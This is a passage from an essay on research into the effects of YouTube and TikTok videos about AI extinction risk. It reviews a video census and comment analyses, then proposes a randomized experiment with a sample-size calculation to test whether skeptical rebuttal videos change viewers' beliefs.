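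*Memes > Doom* is the closest thing to a census of AI videos. It analyzes about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026 with more than two billion views in total. The researchers found the videos by keyword search, transcribed them automatically and used language models to sort them by attitude and topic, with people checking samples. They then weighted each topic by views. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that opposed it by about three to one.

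Existential risk made up 8 percent of the content opposed to AI, behind creative theft at 22 percent and deepfakes and misinformation at 19 percent. If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, extinction accounted for about 2 percent of what people watched, so a typical viewer of AI videos may see neither a warning about extinction nor a reply to one. Many of the most popular videos on the subject simply showed Geoffrey Hinton or another well-known figure giving a warning.

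The categories don't separate people who doubt AI will cause extinction from anyone else, though. Brown thinks AI is dangerous now but won't kill us all, so one of his videos could count as opposition to AI, content about existential risk or a complaint about deepfakes. A reader also objected that the analysis classified what creators thought, not how audiences responded. A video with two million views would count as enthusiasm even if its comment section were full of complaints about "AI slop".

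Comments are a poor substitute for a survey because few viewers write them, and those who do probably feel more strongly than those who don't. Alice, a company that promotes guardrails for AI, sorted 5,328 comments on Oliver's segment to learn what made people anxious. That is about one comment for every 470 views. The AI 2027 film drew 35,000 comments, or one for every 250 views. Nobody knows what the commenters believed before they watched, so comments can show which objections occur to people but not how many viewers changed their minds.

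No published study appears to isolate the effect of videos that are skeptical of AI extinction risk. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi showed people alarming headlines, but none that argued against the alarm. The Seismic researchers later compared messages in favor of regulation and didn't test a skeptical one either. Creators of AI safety videos also know little about their own effect. 80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watches its films or whether they change anyone's behavior.

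### What a sound study would measure

In an experiment, researchers could randomly assign people to watch SciShow's episode, Brown's thirteen-minute reply to it, both in that order, or an unrelated science video. They would ask participants for their views on AI before watching, immediately after and some weeks later. Comparing the group that watched both with the group that watched only the episode would show whether a rebuttal undoes the effect of a warning, and the final round of questions would show whether either effect lasts.

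The groups would have to be fairly large, because a single video seldom changes anyone much. Each group would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1², or nearly 1,600 people, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations at the 5 percent significance level. Four groups would need about 6,300 people, and more if some drop out. That is expensive but possible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people for their experiments.

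Besides asking viewers how worried they are, researchers should ask separately about each of the four claims in the case for existential risk and about trust in AI companies. If a video about the companies' motives lowers a viewer's trust in them but also makes her surer that AI is safe, it has persuaded her of something that evidence about motives doesn't show.

The study should also test what viewers learned. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying”?*, for example, Newport reports that all eight smaller models tested found a serious bug that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos, after testers had isolated the relevant code. He also cites a British government test in which Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 16 for the earlier Opus 4.6. He concludes that AI's hacking ability is improving steadily but that Mythos was not a great leap. A viewer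 who understood him would think less of Anthropic's publicity but still take cyberattacks seriously, while one who only became more cynical would dismiss both.

Researchers could test whether skeptical videos improve viewers' judgment by asking people to rate a mixture of accurate and exaggerated claims about AI. A useful skeptical video would lower belief in the exaggerated claims more than in the accurate ones. If it lowered both equally, it would have made viewers harder to convince without making them better at judging. The same test could show whether warning videos make people more likely to believe exaggerated claims.

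People choose what they watch on YouTube, whereas participants in an experiment watch what researchers give them. To account for this, researchers could ask participants which video they would prefer before assigning one at random. The results for people who preferred Brown's video would best indicate how it affects his usual audience. The results for people who preferred SciShow's episode could indicate how Brown's reply would affect SciShow's viewers if YouTube recommended it to them.
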